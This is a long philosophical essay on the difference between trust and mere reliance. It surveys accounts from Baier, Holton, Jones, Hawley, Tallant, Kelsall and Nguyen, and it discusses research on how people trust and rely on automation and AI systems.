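# Trust and mere reliance: when it is warranted to depend on a person, a tool or an AI system

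## What reliance is, and why trust seems to be something more

Trust and reliance are both ways of depending on someone or something. People rely on alarm clocks, on the weather and on one another. In the sense that interests philosophers, they seem able to trust fewer things, most clearly other people. Much of the modern discussion goes back to an example in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant had habits so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, Baier observes, the neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. They were counting on habits that had nothing to do with them.

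Suppose instead that one neighbour had a coach to catch and asked Kant to knock on her door at five, and that he agreed but overslept. She is no later than the others, but she has a complaint against Kant that they lack, and nobody would find it odd if he apologised to her. In Baier's words, people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

Most philosophers think trust is reliance with something added, but they disagree about what is added. Baier thinks it is reliance on the other person's goodwill. Others think it is a belief that the person has a commitment, or a readiness to hold the person responsible. A few deny that trust is a form of reliance at all. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) argues that trust is instead a belief about what would happen if one relied on the other person.

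### Reliance

Many writers on trust take their account of reliance from the philosopher Richard Holton, whose 1994 definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. To rely on something happening is to plan on it, to "work around the supposition that it will". A person can do this without believing that it will happen. A climber stuck on a ledge with a single old rope may seriously doubt that the rope will hold, yet still rely on it to climb down because there is no other way off.

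So people can decide to rely for purely practical reasons. The climber relies on the rope because every alternative is worse, which is no evidence that the rope will hold. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that trust is different, because people do not come to trust someone on the grounds that trusting would be worthwhile. A man offered a thousand pounds to leave his car keys with a stranger may well do it, but if he were offered the money to trust the stranger, he could not simply decide to do so. Baier similarly notes that most adults cannot obey the words "Trust me!" at will. Either they already trust the speaker, or they want to know why they should. If trust is a kind of reliance, it is odd that the two respond to such different reasons. The paper's solution is that reliance lies in what people do, while trust lies in what they believe about someone they are treating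 as a person, whom they could resent or be grateful to. Trust would then be one ground for relying, and the climber's case shows that there are others.

Holton also distinguishes relying on something happening from relying on a person to do it. Suppose a witness has testified against a violent man and plans her life on the assumption that he will stay in prison. She relies on his staying there, but it would be strange to say that she relies on *him* to stay there, since the walls and guards keep him there and his own choices hardly matter. Kant's neighbours are in a somewhat similar position. Whereas the woman with the coach to catch relies on Kant to knock, they rely on his getting up at the usual hour, and it makes no difference to them whether he does so from principle or because his servant wakes him.

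Relying on a person to do something is closer to trust, but it is not always trust. A blackmailer relies on his victim to decide to pay, yet nobody would say he trusts the victim. Baier lists him with the comedian, the advertiser and the terrorist, who all need other people to react in a certain way.

Baier also points out that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers may keep coming because they have nowhere else to buy food, but they are anxious and count on the newly appointed security guards to scare off anyone who might poison the food again. Their purchases alone might not show that they have lost trust.

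### Trusting someone with something

"Anna trusts Ben" is usually short for a longer sentence that says what she trusts him to do or trusts him with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants while you are on holiday, but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers call this a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X or, in Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. Most of them regard this form as basic and the plain "A trusts B" as built up from it. Paul Faulkner defends the minority view that the plain form has to come first, arguing that an infant trusts its mother without any particular task in mind. Baier herself came to think that her account missed something here, because there are people we would not trust with anything, and we don't reach that judgment by considering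 each thing in turn.

Baier prefers to speak of trusting someone "with C" rather than trusting them "to do X", because trusting someone usually means leaving some decisions to them. A reader of her draft offered the counterexample of a child whom a parent sends to post a letter at the corner, and who seems to have nothing to decide. Baier replied that officials in Washington seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A child who finds the box sealed has to work out what to do, and the parent was trusting the child to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge. This discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because nobody put the nursery's decoration in his care.

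The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives three conditions for trusting someone. The person who trusts must accept being vulnerable to the other, be able to rely on the other's competence, and be able to rely on the other's willingness.

The truster is vulnerable because the trusted person has discretion. A surgeon or plumber who does a bad or dishonest job can often pass it off as an honest judgement that turned out badly, so the patient or householder risks harm that they may never notice. Competence covers more than technical skill. Trusting a friend to be honest with you partly means assuming that she knows what being honest involves in the situation. Everyone agrees that the trusted person must also be willing to do what they are trusted to do. Theories of trust disagree mainly about whether that person must be willing to do it for the right sort of reason.

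What philosophers call therapeutic trust fits the pattern badly. Parents sometimes leave teenagers alone in the house, half expecting a party, because they hope that treating them as responsible will make them responsible. If the teenagers do throw a party, the parents are arguably disappointed but not betrayed, since they half expected it. Some philosophers conclude that trust can exist without the possibility of betrayal, while others conclude that therapeutic trust is less than full trust.

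### Why checking up is thought to reduce trust

Suppose A trusts B to drive the car straight home after work, and then secretly follows B the whole way to make sure. Most people who hear this example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feel that A has stopped trusting B. But A still relies on B, because A needs the car at home and plans on it getting there.

The usual explanation is that trust involves leaving the other person free to let you down, and watching them closely enough to step in takes that freedom away. Reliance doesn't require that freedom, and checking can even increase reliance. A shopkeeper who counts the till every night can rely on new cashiers sooner, because less depends on their honesty. Nobody holds that all checking destroys trust. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's more careful version, more monitoring perhaps means less trust past some threshold, but no one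 has said where that threshold lies.

Some precautions do not seem to undermine trust. A parent who lends a teenager the car for a summer job and buys extra insurance has not thereby shown distrust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this is because insurance limits the damage if things go wrong, whereas tailing the car lowers the chance that the teenager will misuse it. That seems right for these two cases, but monitoring is not always bad for trust in the long run. Someone who has deceived a partner may have to accept being checked on for a while before the partner can trust them again.

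### Trustworthiness, and three senses of "warranted"

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person (or perhaps the thing) they might trust. Each can exist without the other, as when people trust a fraud or suspect an honest employee. This is why "Is this trust warranted?" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on trust distinguishes three meanings.

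Trust is *justified* when it is rational for the person to have it, for instance because the evidence supports it. It is *well-grounded* when the other party really is trustworthy, and *plausible* when the conditions for trust exist. Two people who feel only antagonism toward each other lack those conditions, so they cannot trust each other, wisely or foolishly.

Suppose the neighbour who waters your plants has had your key for three summers. The plants have thrived, nothing has gone missing, and everyone in the building speaks well of her, but she has been reading your letters every summer, including this one. Your trust in her is justified, because all your evidence suggests she is trustworthy, but it is not well-grounded, because she isn't. Now suppose a traveller who is late for a train gives his key to a man he met that morning on the stairs, and the man turns out to be scrupulous. The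 traveller's trust is well-grounded, but it is not justified, because he had too little evidence that the man was trustworthy.

A bad result alone does not show that trust was unwarranted in any of the three senses. A careful, honest neighbour may break her leg on the second day, and then the plants die even though you had good evidence and were right about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes well-grounded trust as entirely eliminating the danger of trusting, but that can only be true of the danger of betrayal, since bad luck is still possible.

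Some philosophers think that trust can be rational because of what it achieves, apart from any evidence that the person is trustworthy. A patient in an emergency room knows nothing about the physician, but trusting her may be the only way to stay calm, and that is a reason of a sort. Pamela Hieronymi objects that the usefulness of trusting someone has no bearing on whether they are trustworthy, and that trust based on its usefulness is not full trust. People do seem to notice the difference when they are the ones being trusted, and they can reasonably complain that someone trusts them only for their own good.

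Trying to justify trust can also weaken it. Someone who examines all the evidence about a friend to remove the risk may end up with a well-supported prediction and no longer quite trust the friend. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. She still thought that people should look when they have some cause for distrust, and it is also common sense to look when a great deal is at stake. Reliance does not have this problem, since a person can inspect a rope thoroughly and still rely on it.

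### How engineers and psychologists use the words

Research on how people use machines developed largely apart from this debate and has its own vocabulary. In the review *Trust in automation* (2004), a standard source, the engineers Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". The attitude is an expectation that an agent, which may be a person or a piece of automation, will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. A pilot who feels confident in the autopilot therefore trusts it in their sense, but on Baier's account merely relies on it, unless an autopilot can have goodwill.

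Lee and See divided the words this way to help explain two opposite kinds of failure. For example, after the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for about a day before it ran aground, whereas paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and intention leads to use if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and still not switch it on, because there is no time or setting it up is more trouble than it is worth. If "trust" meant switching the automation on, a researcher could not tell whether an operator who left it off distrusted it or was just too busy to use it.

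Psychologists tend to distinguish further between perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these often do not match. People say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. Conversely, in one cross-cultural study it describes, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

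Students seem to do something similar. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students considered their human instructors and teaching assistants more credible than AI systems, but turned to the AI systems more because social barriers made it harder to ask a person. The evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it is more useful for suggesting why trust and reliance diverge than for showing how often they do. In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, like the customers in Baier's shop.

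Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, still uses "trust" for an attitude and "reliance" for a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who look for health information, treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a judgement made case by case. It cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how far people rely on AI without affecting their trust in it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews that observed dependence is no substitute for trustworthiness. The warning applies whichever way the two terms are used, since the number of people who follow a system's advice is a fact about those people, not about the system.

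Under both the engineers' and the philosophers' definitions, a person can rely without trusting. The engineers' definition allows trust in an autopilot from the outset, whereas most philosophical accounts require an argument first. From here on, "trust" alone has the philosophers' sense, which involves something more than confident reliance. *Reported trust* is what people tell a researcher about their confidence in a system. Reliance is acting or planning on the supposition that a system will perform, whatever the person feels about it.

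## The trickster, the white flag and the shared lunch: tests for what trust adds

Some theorists think trust adds nothing to reliance except confidence. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, for instance, treats trust as a probability. On his view, you trust someone when you think she is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that cooperating with her is worth considering, whatever her reasons. A blackmailer who is confident that his victim will pay therefore trusts her to pay. Most philosophers think this shows that Gambetta has left something out. They have tried to identify it by proposing a condition for trust and then looking for people who meet it without trusting, or who trust without meeting it.

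### Goodwill

On Baier's account, A trusts B with something when A leaves B in a position to harm it and is confident that B's goodwill towards A will keep B from harming it. This excludes the blackmailer, who relies on fear, and Kant's neighbours, who rely on habit. It also allows trust and mere reliance to occur together. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoners because he cares about his profits, and also trust him to want his customers to stay well.

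Many of Baier's examples involve people who barely know each other, even though "goodwill" suggests friendliness. Travellers fall asleep on trains beside strangers. She reports that burglars and police in Britain used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons. Soldiers who lay down their arms and put out a white flag trust their enemies not to fire.

The white flag is a hard case for Baier's account. An enemy who was trying to kill the surrendering soldiers a minute ago may still wish them dead, and may hold his fire only out of honour or respect for the rules of war. If he fires, their comrades will call it treachery, which suggests that the soldiers had trusted him. Baier allows that the goodwill may be "minimal", but if obeying the rules of war counts as goodwill towards the surrendering men, almost any decent motive will count.

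Estranged parents raise a similar doubt. A mother may be sure that her former husband feels only ill will towards her, and still trust him to look after their daughter at weekends. Goodwill accounts can easily be adjusted to fit this case, because the goodwill she relies on can be towards the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these accounts in a way that allows for this. The adjustment does not help with the white flag, because the soldiers entrust the enemy only with their own lives.

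In both cases people seem to trust without relying on goodwill towards themselves. Holton's confidence trickster, by contrast, relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money but does not trust her. Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* develops the example using the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Suppose Madoff tells an investor that he has nearly all the capital for a deal, that it will fall through without her, and that he and the others are begging her to come in. He is relying on her goodwill. Yet if she turns him down, he will shrug and look for someone else, and if he complained that she had betrayed him, nobody would take him seriously.

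Cogley concludes that trusting someone partly means believing that she *owes* you goodwill, at least in some area of life, as friends and spouses do. Madoff knows that his victim owes him no goodwill, so this account explains why the trickster's reliance isn't trust. It doesn't explain the white flag case, because the surrendering soldiers believe the enemy owes it to them not to shoot, and it would be strange to call that goodwill. Perhaps trust requires believing that the other person owes you something, but not necessarily goodwill.

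### The participant stance

On Holton's own account, which does not mention any motive, A trusts B to do X when A relies on B to do X and takes the participant stance towards B. The term comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson and means treating someone as a person whom one could sensibly resent or thank. For Holton, this means being ready to feel betrayed if B fails to do X and grateful if B does it.

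Holton's example is a drama class exercise in which a student shuts her eyes and lets herself fall, and her classmates catch her. If she relies on them and would feel betrayed if they stepped aside, she trusts them. Now suppose that she thinks of them as she would of cushions. She has noticed that they catch everyone because the teacher marks them down otherwise, and if they dropped her, she would conclude only that she had misjudged the odds. She may be just as sure that they will catch her, but she is relying on them without trusting them. He also thinks that a student can decide to trust her classmates without yet believing that they will catch her.

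He thinks a climber who could equally well take a rope or a partner's hand has a special reason to take the hand, because trusting the partner brings them a little closer. That may be true on an easy climb, but high on a cliff, a climber might reasonably prefer the rope because a partner can get distracted.

The account works well for the white flag and the estranged parents, since these people could all feel betrayed, whatever motive they were relying on. Cogley denies that it works for the trickster. One difficulty is that a vain swindler might really feel betrayed when a victim he had worked on for months backed out. Most people would say he had no right to feel that way, but Holton's condition requires only a readiness to have the feeling. Requiring the feeling to be appropriate would exclude the swindler, but the account would then need to explain what makes it appropriate. *Betrayal,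 Trust and Loyalty* raises a related objection, that accounts which define trust by vulnerability to betrayal leave betrayal itself unexplained.

### Being moved by someone's dependence

Karen Jones's 1996 account keeps goodwill and adds a second condition. A trusts B when A is optimistic that B's goodwill and competence extend to their dealings, and also expects B to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that A is counting on her. The second condition helps explain why people sometimes do not want to be trusted. A woman whose new neighbour asks her to become his children's guardian minds that he is counting on her, but is unlikely to mind his high opinion of her goodwill. The condition also separates trust from reliance on someone who is kind to everybody and would have helped whether or not anyone was counting on her.

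For Jones, optimism is a feeling, closer to hope than to prediction, and it affects how people interpret evidence. Othello trusts Iago and so cannot see a danger that is obvious to everyone else. Cogley replies that beliefs can have the same effect. In the halo effect, for example, people who find someone attractive become more likely to think him kind. Optimism also seems too weak for trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may be optimistic this time despite having stopped trusting the borrower years ago. Cogley therefore replaces the optimism with a belief. Even with this change, a trickster such as Madoff meets Jones's conditions, because he believes that his victim will respond to the thought that he is counting on her.

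Jones later gave up the goodwill condition. In 1996 she had let goodwill include benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. Her later paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains why neither a narrow nor a broad reading works. If goodwill means only friendly feeling, the condition excludes too many trustworthy people, since someone who snarls at everyone on a bad morning can still do what others are counting on her to do. If goodwill also includes traits like honesty and conscientiousness, it becomes "a meaningless catch all" for any positive motive, even one that has nothing to do with the person who trusts.

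The paper's replacement is simpler. B is trustworthy for A in some area of life if B is competent in it and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A stronger reason can outweigh a compelling one, but not easily. It does not matter whether B gives this fact so much weight out of friendship or because she is a conscientious doctor and A is her patient.

Fear cannot play the same part. A frightened employee keeps careful track of what his boss expects, but he does so to avoid punishment. If he learns that nobody will punish him this time, her expectations no longer motivate him. By this test, a soldier who holds his fire because the men with the white flag are counting on it is trustworthy, while one who holds it only because an officer is watching is not.

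B must also be able to tell when A is counting on her, and for what. Otherwise she will meddle where nobody depends on her, or let people down without meaning to. Jones thinks we have the words "trust" and "trustworthy", alongside "reliance" and "reliable", because people can respond to being counted on. Farmers can build an embankment against a river, but the river cannot take into account that they have planted crops beside it. Having a word for this responsiveness helps parents, for instance, teach it to their children.

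### Self-interest

In Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" theory, A trusts B when A expects B to make A's interests part of her own because B wants their relationship to continue. Much commercial trust looks like this. A restaurant owner who knows nothing about a fish supplier's character can still expect decent fish, because the supplier wants next week's order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry tests Hardin's theory with the example of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to have sexual daydreams about them. They have an interest in not being objectified, but he can ignore it as long as they don't know about the daydreams. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, because he wants the relationship to last and looks after enough of their interests to make sure it does. The women would be unlikely to agree if they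 found out, although they could still predict his behaviour as accurately as before.

Hardin uses a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer and a merchant called Trifonov both profit from lending out army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Jones's later paper takes this to show that Trifonov was pursuing his own advantage all along and never responding to the officer's dependence on him, though for a while both would have required the same conduct. Hardin could accept this and say that Trifonov was trustworthy until the relationship stopped paying, but that would not help the officer much, because he needed to know what Trifonov would do at the end.

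Katherine Hawley attacks Hardin's theory by asking what it implies about distrust. As Tallant recounts in *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (2022), she imagines an honourable opponent who is campaigning to have her imprisoned for crimes that the opponent has only imagined. The opponent wishes her ill, and she cannot rely on the opponent for help. If trust were reliance on someone who has taken up one's interests, distrust should be something like refusing to rely on someone working against them, and Hawley would have to distrust her opponent. But she does not have to, because the opponent is honest and above board throughout.

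### Commitments

On Hawley's account, A trusts B to do X when A believes that B has a commitment to do X and relies on B to meet it. A distrusts B when A believes that B has this commitment but does not rely on B to meet it. B's motive does not matter. Commitments, in Hawley's broad sense, can be unspoken or trivial, and some come with a role whether or not the person wants them.

In her best-known example, a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much food to work, and you rely on her leftovers for lunch. One day she brings the right amount and you go hungry, but you have no complaint against her. In a second version, the two of you enjoy eating together, she tells you what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If she then brings only enough for herself, you can reasonably expect an apology. She may be no fonder of you and no more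 regular in her habits than in the first version, but this time she has implied that she will bring enough for you.

The first version also shows why distrust needs a commitment. If you notice that she is getting better at judging quantities and start bringing sandwiches, you have stopped relying on her. But it would be unfair to say that you distrust her, since she never committed to feeding you. So there are many things that people should neither trust nor distrust each other to do. Hawley's *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015) gives the example of a colleague who does not remind you when a meeting is. If you trusted her to remind you and are now cross, the fault is yours. A reminder might have been kind, but it would not have shown that she was trustworthy.

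This account handles the earlier cases well. The convention of the white flag commits the other side to hold its fire, however it feels about the men carrying the flag. Estranged parents usually have commitments concerning their child. Madoff's victim has no commitment to invest, so Madoff does not trust her to invest.

Hawley adds a case from an imaginary Wild West with an uneasy truce in town but none in the desert. Two armed strangers who meet in the desert may each try to predict whether the other will shoot. But she thinks neither can appropriately trust or distrust the other, because nobody there has promised, even tacitly, to respect anyone's life. A man who shoots shows many vices, but he isn't being untrustworthy.

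The commitment doesn't have to be made to the person who trusts. Suppose your daughter's friend has promised her a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you won't have to pick your daughter up. Hawley would say that you trust the friend to keep her promise, even though she made it to your daughter.

Well-meaning people can be untrustworthy on this account, because they take on more than they can do. Hawley mentions the nice person who cannot say no and so misses deadlines, and the person who overestimates his skills. They could avoid the problem by never committing to anything, but she regards that as a vice too. She also notes that Martin Luther King Jr. recognised well-meaning ineffectiveness as a form of untrustworthiness, alongside outright hostility to Black people. Anyone who thinks of distrust only as suspicion of bad motives will miss well-meaning ineffectiveness.

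Jonathan Tallant objects mostly to the other half of Hawley's definition, the part about relying. In his 2017 paper *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, he describes Hilary, who is choosing a Christmas present. She knows an online shop that promises to deliver by Christmas, and she has every confidence in it, but she buys from a local shop because it is cheaper and she likes to support local companies. She believes that the online shop has a commitment but does not rely on it to meet it, so Hawley's definition implies that she distrusts the shop, which is plainly false. Tallant suggests that distrust requires withholding reliance *because of doubts*, and that someone can trust without relying, so long as she believes that she could rely on the other if the need arose.

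The second case, from Tallant's 2022 paper, is harder to handle by amending the definition. Elizabeth has ordered food for a work dinner on which her promotion may depend. A friend then texts her that the company is sincere but incompetent and has a dire record. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she waits and hopes. She still believes that the company has a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on it to do so. On Hawley's definition she therefore still trusts the company, but in fact she stopped trusting it when she read the text.

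Tallant now proposes that A trusts B to do X when A believes that B ought to do X and would do it if called upon. "Ought" covers more than commitments do, since the strangers in the desert ought not to shoot each other though neither has made a commitment. Hawley thinks this breadth is a reason to define trust by commitments instead. Tallant replies that she has shown only that trust would be inappropriate in the desert, and adds that people often trust when they should not. A traveller who leaves his gun undrawn because he believes that travellers ought to spare one another is trusting the stranger, whether or not that is wise.

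That reply seems fair, but Tallant's account of distrust is less convincing. He holds that distrust always involves uncertainty. On his account, if Marcy has told Jack that she will lie about having poisoned Sam, Jack lacks trust in her but does not distrust her, because he knows what she will do. But many people would say that Jack distrusts her completely.

### Whether trust is a kind of reliance

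The cases of Hilary and Elizabeth are compatible with the idea that trust involves a commitment, but they suggest that we can trust people without relying on them. Joshua Kelsall draws that conclusion in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*. In his version of Hilary's case, Sarah needs a cat sitter and has two friends who would be equally good. She asks Tom because he lives on her street, but she trusts Anna just as much. A regulator may be in a similar position. Suppose it has to apply the same rules to three organisations, one of which is untrustworthy, so it imposes tight controls on all three. It can truthfully tell the other two that it trusts them, even though it is relying on its controls.

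Ordinary speech gives Kelsall some support. "I trust you. You can look after the cat" is natural, while "I rely on you. You can look after the cat" is odd. The observation comes from Domenicucci and Holton, who think it shows that the question of trust comes before the question of reliance. On Kelsall's account, to trust someone is to believe that she would keep a commitment if relied on to do so. He calls acting on such a commitment "trusting reliance", which is roughly what Hawley calls trust.

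The strongest objection comes from therapeutic trust, like that of the parents who leave their teenagers alone in the house. If that is trust, trust cannot be a belief that the other person will do what we rely on them to do. Victoria McGeer goes further and calls it "substantial trust", because a person who relies on someone despite serious doubts seems to trust more than a person who has no doubts.

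Kelsall tests McGeer's view with a couple, Sam and Susan, who stay together after Susan has an affair. Sam seriously doubts her promises but stops himself from checking up on her. If McGeer is right, Sam trusts Susan most right after the affair, when his doubts are worst, which seems backwards. Kelsall cites research in which partners betrayed by infidelity saw their continuing suspicions, and their urge to look at the other's phone, as signs of how little they trusted. Many said they had stayed for other reasons, such as keeping the family together. Kelsall concludes that Sam relies on Susan as he would if he trusted her, and that the trust may come later.

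The philosopher J. Adam Carter argues that Susan might just as well thank Sam for trusting her without believing in her. Kelsall replies that she can be grateful for Sam's conduct and still complain that he does not trust her, if years of her good behaviour leave his doubts unchanged. This seems right about marriages but may be less clear with teenagers, because parents can believe that a teenager is becoming trustworthy without believing that the teenager will behave this weekend.

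Kelsall also suggests a way to partly settle the dispute over motives. People trust one another *as* something, such as a friend, a spouse or an elected politician. Someone who trusts a friend may rightly expect goodwill, because friends owe each other goodwill, but a voter who trusts a politician need only believe that she is committed to public service, for whatever reason. If this is right, Baier was wrong to treat one important kind of trust as if it were all trust.

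### Whether betrayal is the mark of trust

Baier's original remark allowed that people whose trust is broken may merely feel let down, but many later philosophers treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this is a mistake. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down if the defender does not, but "betrayed" would be far too strong. A journal editor will be annoyed if an author misses an agreed deadline, but may well feel betrayed if the author has finished the article and sent it to a rival journal. According to the paper, the difference is loyalty, a commitment to put this person or project ahead of others, and only relationships that depend on loyalty leave people open to betrayal.

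If a bank's server fails and a customer's mortgage payment bounces, she may trust the bank less and move her account, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. On one view, this is because trust is simply a belief that the other party will keep to the norms of the relationship. That belief may need revising when something goes wrong, but feelings of betrayal are a response to signs that the other party does not care about the relationship.

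The bank is a fairly weak example, however, because the server failure was an accident. Customers who learned that the bank had secretly gambled with their deposits might well say that it had betrayed them. Holton's defenders can accept that accidents do not warrant feeling betrayed, and still hold that people who trust are ready to feel that way when a failure does warrant it.

Betrayal without trust is more awkward for them. Suppose a couple no longer love or trust each other and have stayed married out of inertia. For years the wife has not expected her husband to be faithful, but she can still reasonably feel betrayed when she discovers he has a girlfriend. In a more famous case, Judas betrayed Jesus, who is supposed to have known what Judas would do.

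*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* answers by separating the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. Soldiers may surrender while feeling fairly sure that the enemy will shoot them. They distrust the enemy, but they are trusting him by surrendering, because they have no better choice. Similarly, Jesus trusted Judas in practice by keeping him among the apostles. This preserves the link between betrayal and trust, but it means that people can trust someone while distrusting him. Kelsall reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, since he thinks it is trusting reliance that exposes people to betrayal. Neither answer easily fits the wife, who was not counting on her husband's fidelity in any obvious way. His affair seems to be a betrayal because he had promised to be faithful.

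A broken promise does not always betray the person it was made to. Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* gives the example of a farmer, Ben, who has promised to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Locusts attack Ben's farm and Albert's, which is next door, and Ben is so busy fighting them off that he harvests neither friend's crops. Harvesting Albert's would have done more damage than leaving them and dealing with the locusts. Ben owes Andrew an apology, though he has a good excuse. He owes Albert only an explanation, because fighting the locusts served the purpose of his promise to Albert.

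Hinchman describes Albert's trust as disappointed, only in the sense that Ben did not do what he said he would, but not betrayed. Conversely, if Ben had harvested the crops only because someone forced him to, he would have done as he promised and still betrayed his friend's trust. Hinchman thinks this is because a promise invites the other person to plan around it, and so commits the promisor to the needs behind those plans. A promisor who does what he said he would when that defeats the promise's purpose has not honoured this commitment. Albert, for example, should not have to plan for the possibility that Ben will harvest his corn during a swarm.

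### What a machine would need

All these accounts take trust between people as their model, whereas C. Thi Nguyen allows that people can trust objects. The requirements for the trusted party differ a good deal among these accounts, so a machine would find some harder to meet than others. Philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI system qualifies.

| Account | What the trusted party must have or do | What a machine would need |
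|---|---|---|
| Baier | Goodwill towards the person who trusts, or towards what is in its care | To care about people, and not only behave as if it did |
| Holton | Be someone whom it makes sense to resent or thank | To be responsible for what it does |
| Jones in 1996 | Goodwill, competence, and a readiness to respond when someone is counting on it | Goodwill, and the ability to recognise that someone depends on it |
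| Jones later | Competence, and treating the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason | To give weight to people's dependence itself, and not only to a reward or penalty |
| Hardin | An interest in continuing the relationship | Interests of its own, which the relationship serves |
| Hawley and Kelsall | A commitment, which it keeps from any motive | To be able to have commitments, through a promise or a role |
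| Tallant | An obligation to do the thing, and a readiness to do it if called upon | To have obligations, in more than the sense in which a kettle ought to boil |
| Hinchman, on promises | Faithfulness to the point of what it has promised | To give its word, and to recognise when carrying out the words would defeat their purpose |

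## The climbing rope: whether an object can be trusted

Holton's climber can take either her partner's hand or an equally reliable rope. Holton assumes that she can trust her partner but can only rely on the rope, which gives her a reason to take the hand that does not apply to the rope. The objection that a partner can get distracted does not quite refute him, because a climber who thought that might happen would not consider the hand as reliable as the rope. But few real choices are between a hand and a rope that are equally reliable, and if the partner does let go, the climber has to cope with a friend's failure as well as the fall.

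Climbers talk about trusting the rope, and they react with something much sharper than disappointment when one fails. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that they mean the word literally. The usual philosophical view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can rely on chairs and the weather but cannot genuinely trust them, which would mean the climbers are speaking loosely.

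### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen, who is a climber, begins with walking. Most people think about other things when they walk on a pavement. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they look before each step and perhaps test the ground with a foot. They rely on the ground in both places, because they have to put their weight on it, but Nguyen would say that they trust only the pavement. He quotes a trail-running manual whose author tells runners not to trust stiles, wooden bridges or the churned-up earth on either side of them. He must mean that runners should slow down and pay attention, not that they should never step on these things, since there may be no other way across.

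Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do P with a disposition to deflect questions about whether to go on accepting it. He borrows this structure from Holton's work on willpower, in which a resolution is an intention to do something plus a further intention not to let anything deflect the first. A woman who has resolved to run every morning does not reconsider when it drizzles. Similarly, a walker who trusts the pavement does not start worrying about all of it when one slab is uneven.

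You can suspend this attitude, but only for stronger reasons than would normally count against a belief. If you have good reason to think a friend who knows a lot about cinema is wrong about one film's cast, you can check that claim and still take her word about the next film. Nguyen describes distrust as an active habit of questioning, like that of the person in the muddy field. He is neutral towards an average hiking path, neither trusting nor distrusting it, because he may walk along it without thinking but starts to look as soon as it gets bumpy.

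Good evidence is not enough to produce trust of this kind. A novice climber may have read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, and may have chosen a careful partner to hold the other end, but halfway up the wall, already relying on the rope with her life, she still can't stop worrying. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner trains such climbers by having them climb slightly above their last anchor point and jump off, over and over until they are bored, and then do the same from a little higher. A climber probably learns very little about the rope from the hundredth fall, but by then she has stopped thinking about it and can concentrate on climbing. Nguyen thinks that Holton's drama student, who lets herself fall into her classmates' arms, is, like the novice climber, still learning to trust.

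Trust can also disappear while a person's beliefs stay the same. Another driver once lost control on a narrow country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers just as much, but he was constantly suspicious of them.

On this account, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had long since stopped wondering whether he would get up at the usual hour, although Baier used the case to show that they did not. Nguyen can accept this because he offers the unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust, alongside the form that involves goodwill or commitments. People often have both at once, as most drivers do towards other drivers. The neighbours would have only the unquestioning kind, which people also have towards the ground.

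### How an object becomes part of a person's agency

Nguyen thinks we need this attitude because our minds are limited. Someone who questioned everything she depended on would never get anything done. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. He does not work out who added the rice or whether they need it. People treat their own memories similarly. A father who remembers that he has to collect his children at five goes without questioning the memory, and anyone reasoning through a long problem has to use her earlier conclusions without working them all out again.

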